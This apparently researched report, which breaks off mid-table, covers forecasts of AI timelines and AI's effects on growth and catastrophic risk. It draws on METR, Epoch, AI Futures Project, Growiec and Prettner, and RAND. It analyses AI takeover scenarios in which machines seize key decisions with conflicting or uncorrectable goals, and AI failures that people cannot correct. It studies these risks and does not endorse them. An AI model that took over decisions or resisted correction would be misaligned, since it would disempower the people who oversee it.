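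METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse at work that needs judgement than at coding. The human times for the new long tasks are again estimates, so METR can now measure longer horizons, but on weaker evidence than it has for short ones.

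### Epoch's Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch can keep adding harder tests, so unlike a single test, the index has no maximum score. Its points have no meaning by themselves, so a forecaster has to connect them to something else.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the best score at 161 and the rate of growth at 15 points a year. Epoch's own score for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September, was 167. The AI Futures Project also noticed that the leading AI developer's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points, which is one way to interpret the scale in practical terms.

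Progress has sped up on several of Epoch AI's measures, but Epoch cautions that the speed-up may not extend to all kinds of tasks. It found the speed-up mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Developers can train a model on such problems by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers over a very large number of attempts.

### From a 16-hour horizon to a date

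Suppose AI has a 16-hour horizon and a modeller sets the threshold at 2,000 hours, roughly a working year. The number of doublings is log₂(2,000/16), or about 7. A threshold of 200,000 hours, a century of one person's work, is about 13.6 doublings away. The months needed are:

| Threshold | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Starts at 4 months, each doubling 10% quicker | Starts at 4 months, each doubling 10% slower |
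|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours | 28 | 49 | 21 | 38 |
| 200,000 hours | 54 | 95 | 30 | 106 |

Raising the threshold a hundredfold delays arrival by 26 months if the doubling time stays at four months, and by 46 months if it stays at seven. Lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven delays arrival by 21 months for the nearer threshold and 41 for the farther one. The threshold therefore matters at least as much as the speed, and there is far less evidence about the threshold. Counting from May 2026, these steady rates give arrival dates from September 2028 to spring 2034.

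The last two columns show what happens if the doubling time changes. If each doubling is quicker than the one before, for instance because AI speeds up research, a hundredfold higher threshold adds only nine or ten months. If each is slower, it adds more than five years. Specifying the threshold precisely therefore matters much more for someone who expects diminishing returns than for someone who expects strong feedback.

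None of these cases gives a date a century away, because steady exponential growth crosses even very distant thresholds within a decade or so. A model gives a very late date for advanced AI only if growth slows sharply, stops, or raises the horizon without bringing AI closer to the threshold that matters.

### Compute-based forecasts and what replaced them

Older forecasts used computing power, or compute, in place of a measured capability. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much compute it might take to train a transformative model, using comparisons with the human brain, and when someone could afford it. Her median was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the effect of AI on AI research, so progress in his model speeds up as AI takes over more of the work.

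Forecasters can now observe much of what those models had to assume. Cotra has joined METR, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes her saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Her early median forecast now looks too late to most people who follow such trends, but nobody can yet say how far off it was because the event she forecast has not happened.

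The AI Futures Project's current model keeps Davidson's feedback loop but starts from more direct measurements. Its earlier version used METR's horizon to predict when there would be an automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters found this unsatisfactory because they did not know which horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon did.

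In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred a measure called coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the excess over 1. In the simplest version, the time to an automated coder is

doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 at present, a doubling time of five months and a needed uplift of 20. That makes log₂(19), or 4.25 doublings, which take 21 months and end in about May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

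| Change | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Needed uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 | April 2030 |

This forecast depends much less on the threshold than on the starting point. The uplift of 4 is the average from a survey of Anthropic staff, and 1.04 is the low end of what METR found in a study of programmers. METR thought its result was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, on the other hand, may well overrate their tools. Better measurements of today's uplift would therefore narrow the forecast more than further debate about what an automated coder requires.

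The full model turns this calculation into a loop. AI's capability determines what share of coding tasks it can do, and therefore how much coding gets done. More coding speeds up software improvements, which raise AI's capability. Growth in compute and in the number of human researchers also feeds into the loop. After the automated coder, the model also tracks research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

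The forecasters also used METR's horizon and company revenue to estimate when the automated coder would arrive. All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs each time and acknowledge that they may have favoured ones that confirmed their existing views.

### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

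Estimates of the feedback loop relied mostly on judgement until METR examined one company from inside. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on the 11 weeks that four of its researchers spent at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of Epoch's index. METR's overall estimate was about double the earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

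If the pace doubles and AI accounts for 80% of the increase on a logarithmic scale, AI alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses this figure. The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end.

Even a speed-up of 1.7 was unlikely under the AI Futures Project's model. Less than three months earlier, its most aggressive version had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

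The forecasters' simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The full model gives a median of February 2027 when they keep only the simulated histories that match a speed-up of 1.7. But fewer than 4% of the histories in any version showed that speed-up, so this early date depends on the fastest histories from a model that had just been badly wrong. If something outside the model caused the jump, such as a one-off improvement in training, those histories are a poor guide to what comes next. When the forecasters also required the speed-up to have been only 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

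Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind the 1.7 that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's reading of data that METR itself found hard to interpret. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists further limits that METR acknowledged. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the improvement, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make ordinary growth afterwards look like acceleration. The estimate could also be too low if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

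The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should shorten but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. That seems a better reading of a single redacted assessment of one company. Arrival in 2027 still deserves substantial weight, because AI is evidently speeding up its own development to some extent and METR saw no major obstacle in the next 12 months, though with little confidence.

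### What "much harder to build" means

The simplest trend-based model estimates the wait for advanced AI by dividing the number of doublings still needed by the number achieved each year. Advanced AI is much harder to build than such forecasts suggest if it needs many more doublings than they assume or if doublings come much more slowly. This could happen in four main ways, each of which leaves different evidence: the threshold for advanced AI may be distant; growth in compute, power or money may slow; gains on benchmarks may not carry over to real work; or people may halt development for a long time.

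### A distant threshold

AI has repeatedly gone from failing a benchmark to mastering it, and people have then found that it still lacked something important. There may be one more such gap or ten, and we can't tell which from today's test results. Even a 2,000-hour horizon may not be the level that matters. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that, by the end of 2026, AI will have a 50% horizon of years to decades on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, but a 90% horizon of only hours or days. If so, AI will have passed 2,000 hours on one kind of work while remaining far below it on most others.

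The AI Futures Project's uplift method largely avoids this problem for coding. The threshold is based on what a company would do with its staff, and raising the needed uplift from 20 to 32 delays the forecast by only four months. If AI can take over AI research, it might also find the missing layers itself.

A good deal therefore depends on whether the remaining human work is a bottleneck. If AI speeds up a share x of the work by a factor k, and people do the rest one step after another at the old speed, the overall speed-up is

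1 / (1 − x + x/k).

With x at 80%, the overall speedup can't exceed 5, however fast the AI is. Anthropic's employees reported being about 12 times as productive in October, yet the company's rate of progress had only doubled. METR considered the self-reports very weak evidence, and individual output differs from a company's rate of progress, but bottlenecks could explain part of the gap. The threshold is probably distant if the overall speedup stays near 2 as AI takes over more tasks, and probably near if the speedup rises with each further step of automation.

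### Slower growth of compute, power and money

Recent growth can't continue indefinitely, because it has depended on companies spending more each year and taking over chips and factory capacity that once served other purposes. If spending on data centres, already hundreds of billions of dollars, grew by 75% a year, it would be sixteen times as large after five years and take up a noticeable share of the world economy. Power stations and grid connections also take years to build. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that training runs about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's would probably be feasible by 2030. That estimate leaves room for several more years of growth, but gives no reason to expect the same growth in the 2030s.

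Gains from reinforcement learning may slow as well. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* attributes the recent pace of progress to this training method, which used little of the developers' compute at first and so could be scaled up very quickly. Once it uses a large share, it can grow only as fast as total compute, and the post predicts a return to a slower trend in 2026 or 2027. METR's November results show no such slowdown on tasks that a computer can check.

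Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), estimated the possible effect of slower compute growth. In their model, better algorithms come from experiments that need compute, so the horizon grows in proportion to compute. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they found that a one-month horizon at 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than under a simple extrapolation. Their model assumes there is no rapid feedback loop in software alone, which the AI Futures Project considers possible. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, which counts somewhat against a strict link between compute and the horizon. Nobody has yet seen what happens when compute growth slows, so the best evidence will be whether capability keeps rising at the same rate when it does.

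This kind of difficulty also changes the shape of an AI timeline. Suppose nobody knows where the threshold is, and each doubling of the horizon has a 5% chance of crossing it. With three doublings a year, the yearly chance of arrival is 14%. If growth slows to one doubling a year, that chance falls to 5%, even with no new information about the threshold. After five fast years and twenty slow ones, the chance that AI still hasn't arrived is 17%, compared with 2% if the fast growth had lasted all twenty-five years.

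When compute grows rapidly for a period, the chance that advanced AI arrives is concentrated in that period. The AI Futures Project cites slower growth in compute and research staff as one reason its distributions have a long tail of late dates. Brendan Halstead's August forecast shows the same pattern. He gave a 60% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. That corresponds to a hazard of about 27% a year until 2030 and 14% a year from then to 2035. He and his colleagues have since shortened their timelines, but a modeller can change the level of the hazard and still have it decline over time.

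### Gains that stay on the benchmarks

The argument that benchmark results overstate progress has strengthened in the past year. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Naam finds that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and that between June and October the 80% horizon for work inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than extrapolations of the chart predicted.

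A plausible mechanism is that attempts at some tasks take much longer to check than others. Someone training an AI to prove theorems can check millions of attempts quickly, while someone training it to run a café at a profit or choose a good research direction may wait months to learn whether a single attempt worked.

METR has found similar exponential trends outside software, though at different levels, which suggests that AI may become capable of other kinds of work, but later than coding. AI research may also contain enough checkable work for a feedback loop to begin. The AI Futures Project cites preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. The disagreement is also partly due to the two sides studying different companies. METR observed the doubling at Anthropic, but Naam uses little Anthropic data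 because the company has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's.

A forecast depends on whether the gap between benchmarks and real work is constant or growing. Suppose the benchmark horizon is 16 hours and the real-work horizon is half an hour, a thirty-second as long. If both double every four months, the real-work horizon stays five doublings, or 20 months, behind. It reaches 2,000 hours after 48 months, while the benchmark horizon gets there in 28. If the real-work horizon doubles only every eight months, it takes 96 months to reach 2,000 hours.

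Naam's data suggest a growing gap, but they cover only a few months. Employees may also give AI harder and vaguer tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress. A company could settle the question by giving successive models the same sample of real projects and having experts judge the results without knowing which model did the work.

### A long deliberate halt

Any of these forecasts can also fail because people decide not to build the technology. Since August, the AI Futures Project has made its forecasts conditional on no such decision, and it now recommends an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. A user who copies its dates into a catastrophe model without adjustment therefore assumes that no such pause or agreement will happen.

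Stated support for slowing down has grown. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's call for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Each company still loses ground if it slows and its rivals don't. In October, after Amodei's appeal, METR found Anthropic moving at about double its earlier pace. More statements of support would be only weak evidence that a long halt is likely, but compute limits that inspectors can check in both the United States and China would be much stronger evidence.

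Even a modest chance of a halt makes late arrival much more likely. With the 14% yearly chance of arrival from the earlier example, there is a 21% chance that AI hasn't arrived after ten years. Adding a 30% chance that a ten-year halt begins immediately raises this to 45%.

A halt differs from technical difficulty because people can reverse it. If computing power keeps growing during the halt, as it does in Gan's model, several years of delayed progress could follow quickly once the halt ends. A modeller should therefore represent a halt as a period with little or no chance of arrival, followed by a higher chance than before the halt, rather than spread the delay evenly over the century.

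### Official scenarios for 2030

Two official publications from early 2026 leave these possibilities open. The OECD's *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* describes four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treats all four as plausible. Across these scenarios, AI might improve little by 2030, or it might broadly match or surpass human cognition. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts for governments, gives a similar range. It mentions that shortages of data or energy could slow progress, and that AI that speeds up AI research could accelerate it.

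The two sets help check that a model's inputs cover enough cases, but a catastrophe model also needs a probability for each case, and events since then have changed the relative probabilities. Progress did not stop in early 2026, so any stall would now have to begin from a higher level. METR's findings at Anthropic are evidence for acceleration in the short term. They are much weaker evidence about a slowdown that starts near 2030, when compute growth will be harder to sustain.

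## Evidence on how much advanced AI would change growth and risk

A catastrophe model needs a distribution for how much AI would change growth and risk, as well as one for when it will arrive. The evidence on the size of these changes is mostly weaker than the evidence on timelines. A time horizon measures what AI can do, but AI's effect on the economy also depends on which tasks still need people, and its effect on the risk of a pandemic or a war depends on who uses it and for what. Economists have studied growth much more closely than anyone has studied those risks, although the risks matter more to a catastrophe model.

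### How automation could speed up growth

When a machine takes over a task, the direct saving can't exceed what the task used to cost. If AI takes over tasks that make up 5% of the economy's costs and does them 30% more cheaply, the economy gains about 1.5% in total, or 0.15% a year over ten years. The economist Daron Acemoglu models AI as task automation of this kind. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) cites his work among estimates in which narrow AI raises growth by a small to moderate amount.

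They argue that this reasoning fails in two cases. The first is when AI does research, because better technology raises output, some of that output pays for more AI researchers, and they improve the technology further. The second is when AI outperforms people at cognitive tasks of every difficulty, because human thinking then no longer limits output.

As long as some human tasks remain, the gain depends on how easily machine work can replace them. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Let the tasks that AI can do account for a share s of today's costs, and let AI multiply the amount of that work by k while the amount of human work stays the same. Output then rises by a factor of

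[(1 − s) + s · k^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1)),

which becomes k^s when σ is exactly 1. With s at 80%, the results are:

| AI multiplies the work it can do by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 7.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 251 | 650 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.0 | 63,000 | 640,000 |

If the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the remaining human work is a bottleneck, as it can be in AI research, and output in this example can never rise more than fivefold. At 1 or above, the table shows no limit. But machines have to be built out of output, and at exactly 1, output grows more slowly than the stock of machines, so growth from adding machines alone eventually stops.

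Growiec and Prettner's model combines "hardware", which does the physical work, with "software", the information that directs it. Each is of little use without the other. Software currently includes human thinking, which can't be expanded as quickly as the number of machines. Growth therefore depends on technology that makes people more productive, and they set the growth rate at 1.75% a year based on historical data. If AI can do all the thinking, software expands with the stock of computers, and growth can rise towards the 20–30% a year at which computing power has historically grown. The economy doubles in about 40 years at 1.75% and in about three at 25%.

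In this model, fully automating either production or research is enough. The model also assumes that enough investment can get around limits on energy and other physical inputs, which is doubtful over long periods. Twenty years of 25% annual growth would make the economy 87 times as large, and growth may well slow long before then. But even five years at that rate would triple output, which no large economy has done in that time.

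### Growth and extinction in the same scenarios

Growiec and Prettner describe the possible outcomes with four probabilities. Transformative AI, which they define as unaided machines that do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives within a chosen period with probability p₁. It then takes over the most important decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, p₄ is the chance that the AI can't correct its goals when circumstances change. The probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment is

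p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

They illustrate this with sets of values loosely based on the public statements of well-known people, none of whom supplied the numbers. Three of the sets give a similar risk but describe very different futures:

| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | No transformative AI | Transformative AI, no takeover | Takeover that goes well | Extinction or disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
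| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0% | 20% | 64.8% | 15.2% |

A single "probability of doom" is therefore a poor input for a catastrophe model. The chance that people stay in charge and still face nuclear war and pandemics is three in four with the values in the first row, but only one in five with those in the last row.

In these scenarios, growth becomes explosive only if AI takes over. Growiec and Prettner reason that management, politics and war are tasks too, so keeping slow human decision-makers creates a bottleneck that competition will push people to remove. That is plausible for firms in a race but less convincing as a general rule, because people can stay in charge without making every decision. For example, a board can meet once a month however large its company becomes. Human oversight limits growth only if the number of decisions people must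 make rises with output, so a modeller should allow for very fast growth without a takeover.

Growth can also create danger by itself. Growiec and Prettner use a formula from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose argument about wealth and safety Thorstad examined. The hazard rate is proportional to

C^ε / H^β,

where C is consumption and H is what society has accumulated to protect itself. The hazard grows at ε times the growth rate of C, minus β times the growth rate of H. If ε and β are equal, protection has to grow as fast as consumption just to keep the hazard level, and in an economy growing at 25% it has to double about every three years.

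An AI whose goals became fixed before anyone noticed the danger might not add any protection. The paper also considers a gentler assumption for this case, in which the hazard rises only with the logarithm of consumption. If consumption starts at its minimum and grows at rate g, the average time to extinction is √(π/(2εg)). With ε at 0.001, the average is 300 years at 1.75% growth and 72 years at 30%. Nobody has measured ε, so these figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

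### How much risk would faster growth be worth?

The economist Charles Jones has studied how much extinction risk a society should accept in exchange for AI-driven growth, and Growiec and Prettner build on his work. Both analyses find that the answer depends mainly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which they measure by θ. If θ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, but if θ is above 1, welfare has an upper limit.

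Growiec and Prettner model a planner who can choose 1.75% growth without AI or 30% growth with a one-off chance of immediate extinction. With a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts a risk of up to 45% if θ is 1, but only 0.28% if θ is 1.5, a value they consider realistic. Jones treats the risk as a single event, while Growiec and Prettner also consider delayed extinction. With θ at 1.5, their planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the takeover.

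The very low tolerances depend on an assumption that is easy to miss. The model gives death the same value as bare subsistence, so the result depends on how far above subsistence people live now. The published figures imply that people consume about 47,000 times what they need to survive, which looks like yearly spending in dollars, not a multiple of subsistence. Changing the multiple to 50 gives:

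| θ | Highest acceptable risk, as published | Highest acceptable risk if people consume 50 times subsistence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.1% |

The planner is still cautious at the higher values of θ, but far less so. These figures matter to a user who wants to put a value on a catastrophe model's results, but none of them is evidence about what AI will do. Such a user should check the units before adopting 0.28%.

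### What economists and forecasters expect

The growth rates in these models are assumptions. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) instead collected forecasts for the United States in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, the survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

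Participants gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). In the moderate one, it completes five-day coding tasks and runs research laboratories with some supervision. In the rapid one, it outperforms all software engineers, runs businesses at the level of a highly competent chief executive, invents important technologies by itself and controls robots that do nearly all household and factory work faster than people. The economists gave the moderate scenario 47% and the rapid one 14%, leaving 39% for the slow one.

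Their median forecast for economic growth, without assuming any scenario, was 2.5% a year. The abstract of *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* compares this with typical baseline forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. Morningstar gives the economists' figure for slow progress and the AI experts' figure for rapid progress. The table adds a participating superforecaster who blogs as Bayesian Investor and gave the rapid scenario 49%:

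| Forecast | Yearly growth, 2050 forecast | Size of the economy after 20 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Economists, slow progress | 2.0% | 1.5 times |
| Economists, no scenario assumed | 2.5% | 1.6 times |
| Economists, rapid progress | 3.5% | 2.0 times |
| AI experts, rapid progress | 5.3% | 2.8 times |
| Bayesian Investor, no scenario assumed | 32% | 258 times |

The economists explained why they expected so little change. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build, and human labour remains a bottleneck in some industries. An ageing population, trade wars and political instability could cancel part of the gain. Several economists also pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10% a year.

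Those with the highest growth forecasts expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh all of this. The economists as a group also thought AI could add most to growth through research, so the two sides agree on the mechanism but not on how large its effect would be.

In the rapid scenario, the economists' 80% interval for growth in 2050 runs from 1.0% to 7.0%, while their medians for slow and rapid progress are only 1.5 percentage points apart. Most of their uncertainty about growth would therefore remain even if they knew how capable AI will be in 2030. This is a good reason for catastrophe models to treat transformativeness and the timeline as separate inputs.

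Some of the economists mentioned war, social collapse and existential risk from AI as reasons why growth might be poor in the rapid scenario, and others thought that many people might stop working. Growth of 1%, at the lower end of the interval, could therefore mean either that AI had little effect or that it wrecked the economy. A modeller who assumes that every low growth forecast predicts modest effects from AI will misread some of them.

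The economists give growth above 7% only about a one in ten chance in the rapid scenario, which looks too low. The scenario falls short of Growiec and Prettner's definition of transformative AI, so bottlenecks could explain slow growth in 2030. But the forecast is for two decades later, when AI that could already invent technologies and run companies in 2030 would have had time to remove those bottlenecks. The economists may be right that regulation, energy or people's preference for human services would still limit growth, but the precedents they rely on all come from economies in which people did the research.

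Bayesian Investor's 32% growth rate is slightly above even the range that Growiec and Prettner derive for a fully automated economy, and it would have to last for two decades. A modeller can represent the disagreement better by putting some probability on growth near historical rates and some on growth above 20% than by using one intermediate figure of 8%, which hardly anyone in the debate defends.

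### Why small effects so far settle little

In April 2026, Growiec and Prettner wrote that AI's transformative economic effects still lay in the future, though some researchers already claimed that AGI had arrived. The lack of such effects by then is only weak evidence for the economists' view, because most theories in which AI eventually transforms the economy also predict a slow start.

One reason AI may be slow to raise growth is that firms have to reorganise before a new technology makes them more productive. Growiec and Prettner describe a J-curve, in which productivity stagnates or falls while firms invest in new ways of working, and rises only later. Spending on computers and data centres also draws money away from other uses before it produces much.

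Bottlenecks also delay the gains. If σ is 0.5 and AI does a thousand times as much of any work it takes over, automating tasks that make up half of the economy's costs only doubles output. Automating 90% raises output about tenfold, 99% about 91-fold and all of it a thousandfold. These figures exaggerate how quickly AI could expand the work it does, but they show why the largest gains may come from automating the last few tasks.

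Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that AI will always be an ordinary technology and that it will transform the economy later. Small measured effects by 2026 had a 95% chance under the first view and an 80% chance under the second. Seeing small effects therefore raises the probability of the first view only from 50% to 54%. The same observation is much stronger evidence against a prediction of an economic explosion by 2026.

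The longer AI goes without a large effect on growth, the less plausible it becomes that the effect is only delayed. If AI carries out most research at several companies for some years and their products don't improve any faster, the view that AI will have only ordinary effects on growth will deserve much more weight. National growth figures are a poor early test, because AI can transform a small industry before it visibly affects the whole economy. The output of firms that have already reorganised around AI would be more informative.

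### Danger without growth

A catastrophe model needs hazard rates but doesn't need a growth rate, and AI could change hazard rates while barely affecting the economy. Suppose 100 people in the world could create a pathogen that causes a catastrophic pandemic, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of doing so in any year. The total risk is 0.1% a year. If AI gives the same ability to another 900 people with the same inclinations, the risk rises to about 1% a year, even though 900 people are too few to affect GDP noticeably.

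The International Science Council's *Hazards with escalation potential* (2023) identified ten hazards, out of 302 considered, that could escalate into a global catastrophe. It listed AI separately, together with climate change, as a process that can create, modify or amplify other hazards. In a catastrophe model, AI should therefore alter the existing hazard rates as well as having its own.

The most detailed official treatment is *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a RAND report for the US Department of Homeland Security that covers six kinds of catastrophe. Willis and colleagues say that AI has no physical effect of its own but can make other dangers worse, either because someone uses it to cause harm or because it fails in ways that people don't notice or can't correct. They think existing and near-future systems are capable enough for this,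 so a modeller should not wait for AGI before changing the other hazard rates.

Of the ways AI could lead to nuclear war, Willis and colleagues consider the least likely to be an unintended detonation caused by an AI system with a role in nuclear command. They think it much more likely that a system would wrongly report an incoming attack and lead a human commander to retaliate. AI might also persuade a government that it could find and destroy all of an enemy's missiles in a first strike. AI outside nuclear systems could also raise the risk by helping spies and hackers, or by making military deception so good that rivals stop trusting what they see.

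Willis and colleagues have weaker evidence on pandemics. In a 2022 experiment, researchers changed an AI model for discovering drugs to reward toxicity, and obtained designs for possible chemical weapons. But chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so the experiment is little evidence about pandemics. In another study, a language model suggested how to spread a toxin and a cover story for acquiring a dangerous pathogen. Willis and colleagues stress that an attacker would still need equipment and practical skill. AI might give most of the 900 people in the example the knowledge but leave them unable to use it.

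AI could damage infrastructure without anyone intending harm. In 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital $440 million in one day. Attackers could also corrupt the data that power companies use to train intrusion detection systems, or send false offers of cheap electricity at times of peak demand. Willis and colleagues think the weaknesses of these systems, and the connections between them, would determine whether such a failure became a global catastrophe. A long power failure would matter mainly by making a war or pandemic harder to survive, so a model that includes only hazards able to kill billions will miss it.

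AI could also raise risk by disrupting the labour market. In the rapid scenario, the economists in Karger and colleagues' study expected the share of American adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall, or 10 million job losses. They also expected the richest tenth to own 80% of the country's wealth, a share last seen in 1939. Willis and colleagues argue that social instability makes conflict more likely and international cooperation harder, which could raise the risk of nuclear war and deliberate pandemics. The economists expected growth of 3.5% in the same scenario, a moderate boom, so a modeller who looked only at growth would miss these changes in work and wealth.

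More recent sources agree that AI increases risk but add little about how much. The Federation of American Scientists warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) that AI makes existing risks worse, including cyberattacks and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk and, for 18 of them, put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at more than 10% if nothing changes.

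A 10% chance in five years is a hazard of 2.1% a year, but a modeller can't use that as the risk of collapse. The experts' definition of catastrophe includes any loss above $100 billion, which a bad hurricane season can cause. The 18 risks also overlap, so adding them up would count many events several times.

### How far the RAND assessment can guide a model

Willis and colleagues don't provide a multiplier for any hazard. They say there is no credible probability distribution even for nuclear war, with estimates for this century running from negligible to more than 80%. They call AI's effect "deeply uncertain", meaning that analysts don't know, or can't agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. They found inadequate evidence that AI's influence on other dangers would cause a global catastrophe within 30 years, and no compelling evidence that AI could disempower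 humanity in that time.

Those judgements don't support a low probability, because weak evidence for a danger doesn't show that the danger is small. Willis and colleagues call the chance of disempowerment over 100 years unknowable, and they wrote in 2024, before METR measured the acceleration at Anthropic. A catastrophe model needs a number anyway, because leaving out AI's effect on nuclear war is the same as multiplying the risk by exactly 1. A range of multipliers, such as one third to three, would better reflect the uncertainty.

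AI's effect on other dangers matters much more in a model that includes collapse than in one that counts only extinction. Growiec and Prettner suspect that AI's own extinction risk is several orders of magnitude larger than the background risk it could reduce. They expect humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural risks, and they think nuclear and biological weapons shorten this by perhaps one or two orders of magnitude. If the natural figure is 300,000 years, the background risk is between 0.003% and 0.03% a year, and removing it for a century would lower the chance of extinction by at most about 3 percentage points. But Arepo's pessimistic inputs include a 0.2% yearly chance of collapse to an industrial state, and removing that for a century would prevent an 18% chance of collapse.

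### Protection, and when it comes

AI can also reduce the other risks. Willis and colleagues mention faster development of vaccines and medicines, earlier detection of outbreaks, better tracking of asteroids and new ways to deal with climate change. Growiec and Prettner add that a powerful enough AI might enforce nuclear disarmament or help people settle other planets. They conclude that nobody can know in advance whether AI will raise or lower the background risk.

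In the pathogen example, AI raised the risk from 0.1% to 1% a year. If AI also helped people stop 80% of the resulting pandemics before they became catastrophic, the risk would be 0.2%, still twice the original level. People would have to stop 90% to bring the risk back to 0.1%. The same protection would lower the overall risk from natural outbreaks, because AI doesn't make them more frequent, so deliberate and natural pandemics need separate multipliers.

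The order of events also matters because protection may arrive later than the danger, as Clancy expects. Suppose the annual risk rises from 0.1% to 1% for five years, then falls to 0.05% once protection improves. The five bad years add 4.5 percentage points of cumulative hazard, and each later year removes only 0.05, so offsetting them would take 90 years. The total hazard over a century would be almost unchanged, but a modeller who entered only the long-run multiplier of one half would conclude that AI had made the century much safer.

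Protection against nuclear war depends mostly on what governments choose to do. Better sensors could prevent false alarms, make a first strike more tempting, or both. Keeping people in control of launch decisions removes the least likely of RAND's scenarios but not the more likely one, in which a person acts on bad information.

A user who takes the pandemic risk from forecasts, as Clancy does, should apply a multiplier only for the part of AI's influence that the forecasters left out.

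### Three levels of transformativeness

For a coarse model, three levels cover most of these possibilities. They differ in what AI does to the model's probabilities, and the growth rate is secondary:

| Level | Growth | Risk from other dangers | Ways out of the time of perils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool | Close to historical rates | Almost unchanged | Unchanged |
| Changer of other risks | Slow or fast | Each danger has its own multiplier, which may vary over time | No sudden exit through AI, but extinction or collapse becomes more or less likely |
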